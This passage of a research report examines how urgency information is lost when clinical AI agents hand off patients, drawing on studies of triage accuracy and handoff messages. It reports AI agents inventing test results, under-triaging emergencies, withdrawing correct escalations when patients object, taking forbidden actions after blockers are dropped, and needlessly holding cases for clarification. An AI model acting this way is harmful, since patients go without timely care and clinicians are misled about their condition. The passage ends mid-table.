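Here G_M is the total loss when the agent starts from the summary, G_H is the total loss when it starts from the full history, and A is the extra loss that the longer context would cause on its own. Leaving out A can hide the damage from the handoff. In the paper's experiment, a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, kept the running balance of a financial ledger. Steps failed 5.2% of the time when the agent continued from the full history and 2.0% when it started from a summary, so the summary looked harmless. Over five transactions, the summary reduced the loss by about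 0.146, but the shorter context alone should have reduced it by 0.172. The difference, 0.026, is the handoff tax on the steps. The estimate was noisy, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.16, so the true tax could be zero.

The model also gives the point at which splitting a task starts to pay. Suppose that a new agent takes over after every step, and that each extra token in the context adds the same small amount, λ, to the loss. Let k be the number of tokens each step adds and s the length of the summary. Splitting wins when the number of steps exceeds

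2(h + λs) ÷ λk

Anchan and Sen work an example with plausible, invented values: h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, k = 400 and s = 300. The numerator is then 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) = 0.043 and the denominator is 0.002, which gives 21.5. One agent should therefore handle a task of up to 21 steps, and a chain should handle a longer one. In a long task, each agent should ideally take √(2h ÷ λk) steps, here between four and five, rather than hand off after every step.

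The crossover point depends heavily on the inputs. If the handoff tax rises to 0.05, the chain doesn't outperform a single agent until step 52. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, as a long scan report might, the same formula gives a crossover at step 5. A short emergency visit with few documents may therefore suit one agent, while a long stay with thousands of readings may need fresh contexts.

In a test of the model on ledgers, a chain with a new agent every five transactions reached the right final balance in 64% of 20-step ledgers, compared with 49% for a single agent. At 100 steps, the figures were 10% and 0%. The model had predicted that the chain would overtake the single agent at about 10 steps, but the shortest ledgers tested had 20. The test also used only one language model, and a ledger is much tidier than a patient's record.

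The handoff tax is an average, so it can hide the loss of one crucial finding, just as the averages from the simulated handoffs between doctors can. A hospital that uses this measure should run the paired test on patients whose urgency depends on an early finding, and count missed dangers separately from other mistakes.

A single agent can lose the urgency signal too. In another experiment, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. Wrong answers stayed at around 5%, but the share of replies that left out a required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was at the top, far from the question. As a patient's record grows, an instruction such as "alert a nurse if the NEWS2 score reaches 7" could lose its effect in the same way. Anchan and Sen suggest repeating the instruction beside the question, though they did not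 test this.

### When coordination lowers accuracy

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. They gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, so every message between agents left less computing for the task. None of the tasks was clinical.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. In a coordinated team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory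 that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work.

A patient's visit involves both kinds of work. Agents can search old notes and check for drug interactions at the same time, as in the financial research. Whether she can go home depends on the working diagnosis, which depends on her test results, so that decision resembles the planning task.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce accuracy once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The Stanford results roughly fit that pattern, since the best single agent scored 75.6% and the best team scored only 1.8 points higher. But the 45% threshold is a rule of thumb from other fields. The statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results on combinations not used to fit it, although it picked the best team structure for 87% of them.

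This work estimated that teams whose agents worked without checking one another "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how much more often tasks failed. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and the estimated amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors. Adding a coordinator also doesn't make up for dividing a task badly. On the Minecraft planning task, coordinated teams succeeded half as often as a single agent.

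### Relay, shared record and coordinator

If a hospital splits a patient's care between agents, perhaps because it buys triage and discharge software from different companies, it has to choose how information moves between the agents. In a relay, each agent passes a message to the next. With a shared record, all the agents read and write the same patient file. With a coordinator, one agent sees every stage and directs the others. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies used a sequence of agents and 36% used a supervising agent. Kim and colleagues did not test a relay, so their results apply to relays only by analogy.

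| Arrangement | What happens to the urgency signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | It survives only if every sender includes it | A later agent cannot recover an omitted finding or check a phrase such as "vitals stable" |
| Shared record | The original readings stay available, with their times | An agent may not look for them, or may not see that they matter |
| Coordinator | One agent can compare the discharge plan with the findings at triage | One misjudgement can affect every stage |

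For the 71-year-old, a relay is the riskiest of the three. A shared record keeps her confusion and her first blood pressure reading available, so a later agent can correct a misleading summary, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will. The Stanford agents had access to the full conversation, and the diagnosis agent still invented results.

A coordinator can detect that a plan to send a patient home conflicts with her condition on arrival, but only if it reads the original findings. A coordinator that works mainly from summaries, as Vivaldi's synthesizer does, misses whatever they leave out.

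The coordinator's instructions matter as much as its position. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* describes a team of agents that looked for "red flags", warning signs that a headache may have a dangerous cause. With prompts based on clinical guidelines, the team beat single models of every size tested. With simple questions instead, the team did not consistently beat a single model with the guideline prompts. The gains were largest for small and medium-sized models.

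None of these studies compared a relay, a shared record and a coordinator on the same patients, so any ranking depends partly on reasoning about what information each agent has access to. On present evidence, the safest starting point is one agent per patient with access to the whole record, and helper agents only for jobs that don't depend on one another, such as calculating a dose or searching old notes. If separate triage and discharge agents are unavoidable, both should read the same record, and a program should copy the vital signs into it directly.

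## Setting the urgency level at triage

Later agents can preserve only the urgency that the triage agent captured. If nobody asks about the 71-year-old's confusion and the triage agent puts her at level 4, she will wait too long even if every later handoff is perfect. So besides choosing a level, the triage agent has to record enough information for another agent or a nurse to tell if the level is wrong.

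### Questions before a level

Current language models usually recognise obvious emergencies but are less reliable when they must ask questions to uncover the danger. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models as primary-care assistants, each in 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. The researchers, who work for Amazon, gave the models the patient's record and 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and renewing prescriptions. They withheld the story behind the request, so the model had to ask for it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass.

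Pass rates for triage ranged from 32% for the two weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even weak models escalated clear emergencies. The most common fault was recommending a level of care after asking too few questions, especially when the patient had made an administrative request. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe a patient who wants to change pharmacy but whose record shows several medicines, suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms. Agents often handled such requests without asking any clinical questions. General ability did not guarantee good triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of conversations on safety but 36% on triage.

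Agents also did worse with sceptical, stoic or terse patients, and some of the weakest agents withdrew a correct escalation when the patient objected.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The two scoring models were also among the models tested and ranked first and second overall, although the conversations they scored didn't include model names. But they scored triage about half a point lower than clinicians did, so clinicians might have passed more conversations. Conversations that gave an agent little to triage scored 4 by default, which raises the pass rates.

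Suppose the 71-year-old's daughter had contacted such an agent only to renew an antibiotic for her mother's urinary infection. The agent could send the renewal and complete the task without learning about the confusion. Two or three questions would reveal it: whether her mother is behaving normally, when that changed, and whether she has a fever. A confused patient may not answer reliably, so the agent should ask the daughter or the ambulance crew. It should also ask about medicines, because a beta-blocker can keep the pulse normal in someone who is seriously ill.

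Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend building this screening into the agent instead of leaving it to the model's judgement. When they wrote clinical screening rules into an agent's instructions, the agent passed nearly 99% of conversations on every measure. They designed those rules using the benchmark's results, so the agent might do less well elsewhere.

### The worst reading and the latest one

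The next step is to record the vital signs, with the time of each reading and any treatment given between readings. If the triage agent stores only the 71-year-old's latest reading, later agents will have no record of how low her blood pressure fell in the ambulance.

An agent with access to earlier readings can fetch them itself. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a remote-monitoring agent that assesses blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients' homes. For every reading, Sentinel retrieved the patient's conditions, medicines, past visits and vital-sign history, and it could also search clinical notes and call records. It averaged 14.2 tool calls for readings it classed as emergencies and 8.7 for those it classed as needing no action.

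A language model may not use vital signs well even when it has them. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which models from 2024 assigned Emergency Severity Index levels to 2,000 real emergency cases. Adding vital signs to the symptoms raised exact agreement with the recorded level by only 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. A program that computes NEWS2 and flags dangerous values is a sensible safeguard, because it applies the same thresholds every time.

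### The pull towards the middle

In Gaber and colleagues' study, the models matched the recorded level in 58% to 66% of cases, but none was accurate at the most severe levels. The more recent *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found a similar weakness in a consumer product. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It also sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026).

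Both errors move patients towards the middle of the scale. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer thought the errors probably reflected the distribution of the training data. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* notes that the product caught textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. But when a case played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high. A relative who calls the 71-year-old's illness "just another urinary infection" could have that effect on a triage agent.

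*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises a serious objection to the test. The prompt required a single letter from A to D and a numerical confidence score, and banned clarifying questions, which is not how patients talk to a chatbot. The reply also cites research on open-weight models in which internal features linked to medical content responded to the patient's story but were inactive when the model chose its letter. Its own experiment tested six models on all 60 cases in four formats. Every format contained the same clinical information, so missing facts could not explain any difference between them.

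The objection weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of what happens to ordinary users. It is less reassuring about a chain of agents, because a triage agent often has to return one label from a fixed list with nobody available to answer a question. That is close to the format criticised in the reply. The designer can let the agent ask questions and reason in free text before it assigns the urgency level.

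### Giving the decision to a classifier

Another option is to have a separate classifier, not the language model, set the final urgency level. Ibrahim, AlSanousi and Serag (2026), in *TriAgent*, did this after finding that their language model tended to choose the middle tier and focused too much on the presenting complaint. TriAgent first infers the main complaint from the patient's own account. A decision-tree classifier, trained on 415,423 past emergency visits, then combines the complaint with seven triage measurements and the way the patient arrived. If the classifier estimates the probability of the "critical" tier at above 0.183, TriAgent puts the patient in that tier. This low threshold causes more false alarms but misses fewer critical patients.

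Ibrahim and colleagues tested TriAgent on 1,000 real visits, replacing each discharge note with an incomplete first-person account. TriAgent recognised 85.0% of the critical (level 1) patients and assigned 65.7% of all patients to the correct tier out of three. The same language model working alone, with the same measurements, recognised 14.7% of the critical patients and assigned 43.4% of all patients correctly.

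Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the gap to TriAgent's architecture. But only TriAgent had a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of visits from the same database, and that alone could explain much of the gap. The result is better evidence for using a trained classifier than for using several agents.

Level-1 patients also made up a third of the test set, far more than a real department sees. In the test, 72% of TriAgent's critical labels were correct, and the published rates imply that about 17% of the other patients received a critical label. In 1,000 ordinary visits with 10 level-1 patients, the same rates would produce 8 or 9 true alarms and about 160 false ones. There would be fewer false alarms if most of those in the test came from level-2 patients, who are less common in practice.

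Across three runs, TriAgent gave the same urgency tier every time in only half of the cases, because the language model worded the complaint differently from run to run. The decision to use the emergency route was more consistent, at 93.3%.

TriAgent also didn't always send correctly labelled patients down the emergency route. It labelled about 284 level-1 patients as critical, but only 216 patients of any kind took that route. On those counts, at least 68 correctly labelled patients took the slower route, which had a median time of 186 seconds instead of 64. The two-minute difference may not matter much, but an auditor should check that the urgency level determines the route.

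### How people compare

Human triage is an imperfect standard, since even experienced nurses often choose the wrong level. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a pooled agreement of 0.79 between raters using the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual studies ranged from 0.46 to 0.98.

In the largest recent comparison, summarised by epocrates, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit, over 46,912 visits. The nurses identified 64.8% of those admitted, and a machine-learning model identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Admission is only a rough stand-in for urgency, so these figures are not rates of mis-triage.

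| Who set the level | Patients | Under-triage | Over-triage | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a review cited by Gaber and colleagues | Field triage, before hospital | 14–34% | 12–31% | Varied between studies |
| TriAgent | Emergency department records | 11.5% | 22.8% | The triage nurse's level |
| Sentinel | Readings taken at home | 8.1% | 22.5% | Majority vote of clinicians |
| ChatGPT Health | Written cases | 52% of emergencies | About 65% of non-urgent cases | Researchers' reference answers |

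The rows show the size of the problem, but they cannot be used to rank people against software because each is based on different patients and a different standard. The ChatGPT Health percentages also cover only the two ends of the scale.

Sentinel's study compared an agent with clinicians on the same readings. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, caught 23 of 24 emergencies (95.8%), but with so few emergencies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 99%. When the researchers tested each clinician against the others' judgements, clinicians caught 60.0% of emergencies and the agent 97.5%. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries, while the agent could search the full record. The researchers work for the company that runs Sentinel. They used past readings and left out 33 on which the clinicians had tied, which were probably among the hardest. Ranji, in *Insights from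 CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that performance in real-world triage is the decisive test, and that clinicians currently do better there.

### Software that advises the nurse

Hospitals have more experience with software that recommends a level to a nurse. Taylor and colleagues studied three American emergency departments before and after the introduction of one such tool between 2021 and 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works and analyses its finances. The tool is a set of machine-learning models, not a language-model agent. It estimates three risks: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 if either of the first two risks is high, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse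 sees the recommendation within seconds, with the reasons in plain language, and may overrule it.

After the tool arrived, nurses assigned levels 4 and 5 to 35.4% of patients, up from 23.9%, and level 3 to 39.7%, down from 48.8%. The share assigned levels 1 and 2 fell from about 27% to 25%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes.

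This is good evidence that advice can change what nurses do and may speed up a department. It doesn't show whether the patients who moved to less urgent levels were safe there, because shorter stays and different proportions of patients at each level could occur whether under-triage rose or fell. The study also had no comparison departments without the tool, and several of the researchers work for the Danaher group of companies, including its diagnostics business. For a designer, the most useful feature is probably that the nurse sees the reasons and still makes the decision.

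### Findings and unknowns

Giving reasons for an urgency level helps only if the reasons match the level. DHInsights reports a case of early respiratory failure in which ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation and then advised the patient to wait. A receiving agent that read only the advice would have missed the danger.

The triage agent should therefore record each finding that supports the level in its own field, and a program should check the level against the findings. For example, the program could reject any level from 3 to 5 when "new confusion" is recorded. This check would catch a contradiction like the one in the respiratory case, but not a finding that nobody recorded.

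A confidence score is a poor substitute for saying what is unknown. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high". The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time. Missing information does not explain these errors, because the chatbots' instructions defined the triage levels and each patient's message contained all the facts needed to choose one.

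A list of unknowns is useful because someone can act on each item. Staff who see "lactate pending" can look for the result, and if they see "usual mental state unknown" they can ask the family. Blank fields also need a label. Ibrahim and colleagues found that missing vital signs predicted greater urgency, since staff often skip routine charting for the sickest patients. An agent that treats a blank as normal could therefore misjudge the patients in most danger.

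Missing information can also lead an agent to delay action unnecessarily. In 11 of 20 cases that a physician reviewed from an early version of TriAgent, the system recommended holding until someone clarified the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues then removed that option and required conditional orders, such as giving fluids and reassessing if the systolic blood pressure falls below 90. None of the 1,000 later test cases ended on hold. The physician rated the new version acceptable on all 20 original cases, up from 12, but those cases had prompted the changes.

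TriAgent also lists the serious diagnoses that nobody has ruled out, with the test that would rule out each one. A diagnosis on this list can raise a patient to "urgent" but not to "critical", because Ibrahim and colleagues did not want to treat all uncertainty as an emergency.

### A time as well as a level

Three of Sentinel's four levels include a deadline. "Emergency" means that a clinician contacts the patient within 60 minutes, "urgent" means within 24 hours, and "monitor" means a review within 14 days. The fourth level requires no action. A program can use these deadlines to check whether a case is overdue, which it could not do from a level alone.

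For the Emergency Severity Index, a deadline has to come from the hospital's own rule. As soon as the agent assigns the level, it should convert that rule into a clock time, such as "by 14:20", which stays correct when copied later. If the message says "within 10 minutes" and another agent copies it half an hour later, the patient appears to have 10 minutes left. TriAgent's records include the time each module finished, but have no field for the time by which someone must see the patient.

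### Converting between scales

Agents from different suppliers may express urgency on different scales. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, gives a request such as a referral or a laboratory test one of four priorities, in rising order: routine, urgent, asap and stat. The FHIR column below is one reasonable but unofficial conversion from the Emergency Severity Index. The last column is the conversion Ibrahim and colleagues used.

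| Level | What it means | FHIR priority | TriAgent tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | stat | critical |
| 2 | High-risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress | asap | urgent |
| 3 | Likely to need two or more kinds of resource | urgent | routine |
| 4 | Likely to need one kind | routine | routine |
| 5 | Likely to need none | routine | routine |

Five levels can't fit into four codes unless at least two share a code. Here levels 4 and 5 share "routine", so the next agent can't tell whether the nurse expected the patient to need a test, and it can only guess between the two levels if it converts the code back. This loss is fairly harmless, whereas merging levels 1 and 2 under "stat" instead would hide which patient needs help with breathing right now.

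The conversion also changes what level 3 means. A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray becomes "urgent" in FHIR because of the expected workload. ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) notes that levels 3 to 5 take only limited account of risk. TriAgent's conversion instead places all level-3 patients in the "routine" tier, including any with a real risk of getting worse. Even two scales numbered 1 to 5 can differ. The tool that Levin and colleagues describe separates levels 3 to 5 by the chance of admission rather than the number of resources.

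Systems also use the same word for different levels of urgency. "Urgent" means level 2 in TriAgent, level 3 in the FHIR column, and contact within 24 hours in Sentinel. If TriAgent labelled the 71-year-old "urgent" and the next agent used Sentinel's definitions, she could wait a day for treatment she needs within minutes. The message should therefore include the original level and the name of its scale beside any converted code, and each new conversion should start from that original level.

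### The record for the 71-year-old

Suppose she reaches the hospital at 14:10, and the hospital requires a doctor to see level-2 patients within 10 minutes. After the questions, the triage agent's record could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answers | Her daughter says the confusion began this morning and is not usual for her |
| Worst vital signs | 86/50 at 13:40, in the ambulance, before fluids; NEWS2 score 7 |
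| Latest vital signs | 112/68 at 14:10, after fluids; NEWS2 score 4 |
| Level | Emergency Severity Index level 2; FHIR priority asap |
| Findings behind the level | Age 71, fever, new confusion, low blood pressure before fluids |
| Unknown | Lactate pending; source of infection not confirmed; whether her blood pressure will hold without more fluids |
| Doctor to see her by | 14:20 |

A nurse who thinks the patient needs more fluids immediately can raise the level to 1 and add that reason. If a later agent proposes level 4 because the patient's blood pressure is now normal, a program can reject the change because her new confusion is still on the list and nobody has explained it.

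## Writing the handoff message

The triage agent's record for the 71-year-old now holds her triage level, the findings behind it and a deadline. Unless the designer also gives the diagnostic agent access to that record, the agent will receive only what the triage agent puts in the handoff message.

### What the receiving agent cannot recover

An agent that has only the message cannot work out an urgency that the message left out, however capable the model is. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this precise. Let U be the patient's true urgency, M the message and D the receiving agent's decision. If the agent learns about the patient only through the message, then

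I(D; U) ≤ I(M; U)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The decision therefore cannot contain more information about the patient's urgency than the message does.

Suppose the agent receives 100 patients, each described only as "urinary infection, vitals stable", and five of them, including the 71-year-old, are in danger. The agent has no basis for treating those five differently. It can send all 100 for urgent review, which means 95 false alarms, or none, which means five missed emergencies. It may know from medical knowledge that about one in twenty such patients is in danger, which would help it choose between those policies but not identify the five.

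The inequality holds only while the message is the agent's only source, so access to the original record or the sender can lift the limit. Even under that limit, a short message can keep everything that bears on urgency. The limit also applies only to information missing from the message, so a careful reader may still act on a danger that the message states weakly.

### How losses add up

If each handoff keeps an urgent flag 95% of the time and nobody restores lost flags, 85.7% of urgent patients still have the flag after three handoffs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857). About 143 of every 1,000 lose it. For 99% to keep it, each handoff could lose only about one flag in 300.

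The 85.7% figure is exact if 95% of the flags that reach each handoff survive it. If a tester instead tries each handoff separately on the same intact messages, the result for the whole chain depends on whether the handoffs fail on the same patients.

| Who loses the flag | Flags delivered after three handoffs |
|---|---|
| The same 5% of patients at every handoff | 95% |
| A random 5% each time, independently | 85.7% |
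| A different 5% each time, with no overlap | 85% |

Correlated losses therefore give a better average, but the harm falls on one group, perhaps older patients whose vital signs look nearly normal. Such losses are likely when one model writes every message, because it will tend to overlook the same kind of patient each time. For the same reason, asking the model to check its own messages will catch few of the errors.

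If a handoff weakens the urgency of a message without removing it, the total can be worse than any row of the table. If the triage agent turns "a doctor must see her by 14:20" into "should be seen soon", the next agent starts from a weaker message, and a 95% survival rate measured on intact messages no longer applies.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

A message can mention a danger and still fail to protect the patient. Sun, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) using "blockers", unresolved conditions that forbid an action. Their tasks came from office work, such as a request to share a document that still needed security approval. They described each blocker with four fields, which are easy to apply to a patient.

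| Field | Office example | For the 71-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the document | Do not send her home |
| Prerequisite | Security approval | A doctor has assessed her confusion and reviewed the lactate |
| Owner | The security reviewer | The emergency doctor |
| Fallback | Request approval | Keep her on a monitor and repeat the vital signs |

In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewing agent read the full case and correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote the handoff, and an executor agent chose from a list of actions, some of them forbidden. The executor saw the handoff but not the full policy. Its instructions were to take the fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, and not to treat a caveat alone as an obstacle.

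When the handoff passed on the blocker unchanged, the blocker always kept its force and no executor took a forbidden action. Sun and colleagues then tested five kinds of change to the message. The table gives the share of messages in which the blocker lost its force and the share of runs that ended in a forbidden action. The clinical wordings are invented.

| Change | What happens to the blocker | Lost its force | Forbidden action | Clinical equivalent |
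|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Repeated summarising drops some of its fields | 97.2% | 31.9% | "Infection tests under way" |
| Ownership deferral | The writer leaves the check to whoever comes next | 76.7% | 60.8% | "Someone should follow up the lactate" |
| Convergence | Repeated low-risk remarks make a dissenting view look settled | 76.4% | 33.3% | "Everyone agrees she looks better" |
| Plan assimilation | A plan comes first and the blocker becomes a detail of it | 65.3% | 29.2% | "Home this evening, lactate permitting" |
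| Precedent substitution | An earlier case takes the place of current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% | "She was confused last time too and went home" |

Ownership deferral led to forbidden actions about twice as often as any of the others. In one example, an old note looked like authorisation, and the duty to get approval passed to the executor without naming anyone responsible for it. The same problem arises when a handoff message asks for follow-up on a pending lactate result but doesn't say who should do it.

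Summarising did much less harm when the summary kept the blocker's structure. With that structure, 27.8% of blockers lost their force and no executor took a forbidden action. After repeated summarising without it, 88.9% of messages were missing the owner, 86.1% the stop status, and 54.2% the fallback.

Sun and colleagues created these pressures deliberately, so the rates measure how much damage the pressures do, not how often the pressures arise. Across all conditions, including the undamaged controls, the share of blockers that lost their force ranged from 16.2% to 70.4% among the six main model configurations. In a smaller set of additional tests, the share was 2.9% for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning and 17.6% with it, so a hospital cannot assume that a model that reasons for longer will write safer messages.

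### A safe action from a damaged message

The executor sometimes chose a safe action even though the message no longer conveyed the requirement. After one light summary, 25% of blockers were no longer stated as binding, but no executor took a forbidden action, so an auditor who checked only the final actions would have missed the problem.

Sun and colleagues tested this further by running 64 messages, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor set-ups. The executors took a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Adding an instruction to check the visible authorisation cut the rate to 1.6%, even though the messages were unchanged and the blocker still had no force in 95.3% of them.

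Similarly, a discharge agent instructed to look for pending results might keep the 71-year-old in hospital despite a bad message. If the message also goes to an agent that assigns beds, or to her family doctor, they may have no such instruction. An auditor should therefore score the message separately from the action that follows it.

With the check in place, the executor recognised the blocker in 77.3% of runs, but the check does not repair the message, so any later reader would still receive the damaged version. Sun and colleagues repaired the same 64 messages by restoring the missing fields, leaving out one field at a time.

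| Fields restored | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except the owner | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |

In a separate test with newly written messages, the executors took forbidden actions in 81.2% of runs when the messages were not repaired. Restoring only the stop status, as an explicit label, reduced this to 0.0%. Restoring only the fallback reduced it to 10.9%, only the owner to 21.9%, and only the prerequisite to 73.4%.

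The stop label probably matters most because it tells the reader what to do, whereas an agent can acknowledge a fact like "Approval is missing" and still carry on. Much of the label's effect also came from the executor's instructions, which required a fallback for an explicit blocker but allowed the agent to pass over caveats. A receiving agent without that rule might respond to the label less reliably, so a designer needs to supply both.

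The label stopped every forbidden action, but it also needs a prerequisite, because "do not discharge" alone doesn't specify what would make discharge safe. An agent might hold the 71-year-old all night after her doctor has cleared her, or release her because her blood pressure is normal when the concern was her confusion.

### Facts that lose their conditions

Short messages tend to keep facts and drop the phrases that govern how to use them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Facts Without Rules* with 36 invented workplace scenarios, four of them in medical administration. Each transcript contained facts the next agent needed and limiting phrases such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". A language model scored how well the handoff preserved each item, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

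| Model | Limiting phrases, ordinary handoffs | Limiting phrases, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

A larger flagship model did no better under the 25-word limit, scoring 0.526 for limiting phrases and 0.983 for facts. The transcripts averaged 29 words, so even that limit left room for most of the content. A 40-word limit, longer than the average transcript, still lowered the scores for limiting phrases to 0.774 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.711 for Qwen3-32B. The instruction to be brief may cause some of the loss, even when the limit doesn't require cuts.

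The 25-word limit did the most damage to two kinds of phrase that matter in a clinical message. Expressions of uncertainty scored 0.482 for GPT-5-mini and 0.375 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and phrases identifying the source of information scored 0.285 and 0.075. If the message drops "possible", the next agent may treat a suspected urinary infection as established, which is how diagnostic momentum begins. If it drops "her daughter says", the agent cannot tell that the report of confusion came from someone who knows how the patient usually behaves.

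Wang and colleagues also varied the wording of a limit on disclosing sensitive information, then counted how often the next agent disclosed it anyway. Each figure is out of 48 outputs.

| Wording | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit stated | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| An explicit statement that the item is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
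| An explicit order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The large drop comes once the wording names the action to avoid. Clinical notes contain many phrases closer to "use discretion", such as "monitor closely" and "low threshold for review". "Do not discharge her before a doctor reviews the lactate" is likely to work better, though nobody has tested this with clinical instructions.

Telling the writer to preserve the limits did not reliably stop the next agent from disclosing sensitive information. Across several kinds of instruction and template, the next agent did so in 58 of 288 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Agents also seldom added a limit when the source stated none, doing so in three of the 40 such handoffs reviewed manually.

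### Typed fields and prose

A typed field accepts only a defined kind of value, such as a level from 1 to 5, a clock time or an item from a list of forbidden actions. Wang and colleagues tested a typed field that listed the permitted audiences for each fact. With this field, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B disclosed sensitive information in any of its 48 outputs.

The researchers had filled in those lists from the correct answers. When they reversed the meaning of the lists, the three models made 44, 38 and 35 disclosures out of 48, about as many as with no limit. Misspelling the name of the field led to between 14 and 23 disclosures. Smaller error rates did proportionately less harm, with two or three disclosures when 5% of the audience labels were wrong and 11 to 15 when 30% were wrong.

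A wrong value in a clinical field could be worse than vague prose, because software may act on it without anyone reading the reasons. If a model wrongly fills in "discharge permitted: yes" for the 71-year-old, the message will still pass every format check.

Typed fields also don't guarantee that the writer preserves more limiting phrases. In ordinary handoffs, GPT-5-mini preserved them slightly less well in a typed schema (0.938) than in free text (0.976), while DeepSeek-R1-32B did slightly better with the schema (0.834 against 0.781). A plain template with separate sections for facts and context scored highest for both models, at 0.984 for GPT-5-mini and 0.949 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The template also scored highest when Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 scenarios from another research group, with 0.79 against 0.73 for the schema and 0.47 for free text. A limit stated clearly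 in prose prevented disclosure about as well as the correct typed list.

The main argument for typed fields is that ordinary software can use them. A program can reject a message with no owner, sound an alarm at 14:20 or refuse a discharge order while a stop condition is in force. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on synthetic business tasks in which program code caught more violations of stated requirements than a language-model checker did. Most of the remaining risk came from errors in extracting the requirements.

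A program can find an empty field every time, though it can't tell whether an entry of "none" is true. Finding gaps in prose is harder. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a 2026 survey, describes an attempt to find missing items in 5,000 synthetic SBAR notes. A trained classifier scored 0.745 and a prompted language model scored 0.408 on F1 averaged over the categories. The classifier still missed about a quarter of the notes that lacked safety information.

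### Summaries of summaries

A chain loses more information when each agent writes its message from the previous message. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds of a game and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and every agent after the first started from a 300-character note written by the one before. The rules of each game fitted into 300 characters, so a note could contain all of them.

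All six models learned less through the notes than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had typically learned as much as the single agent had after about four. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, lost 19% of what the single agent had gained from experience, and the largest loss was 48%.

Liu then separated the possible causes, using the ten games in which each model had lost most. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol, out of 5.

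| What the next agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
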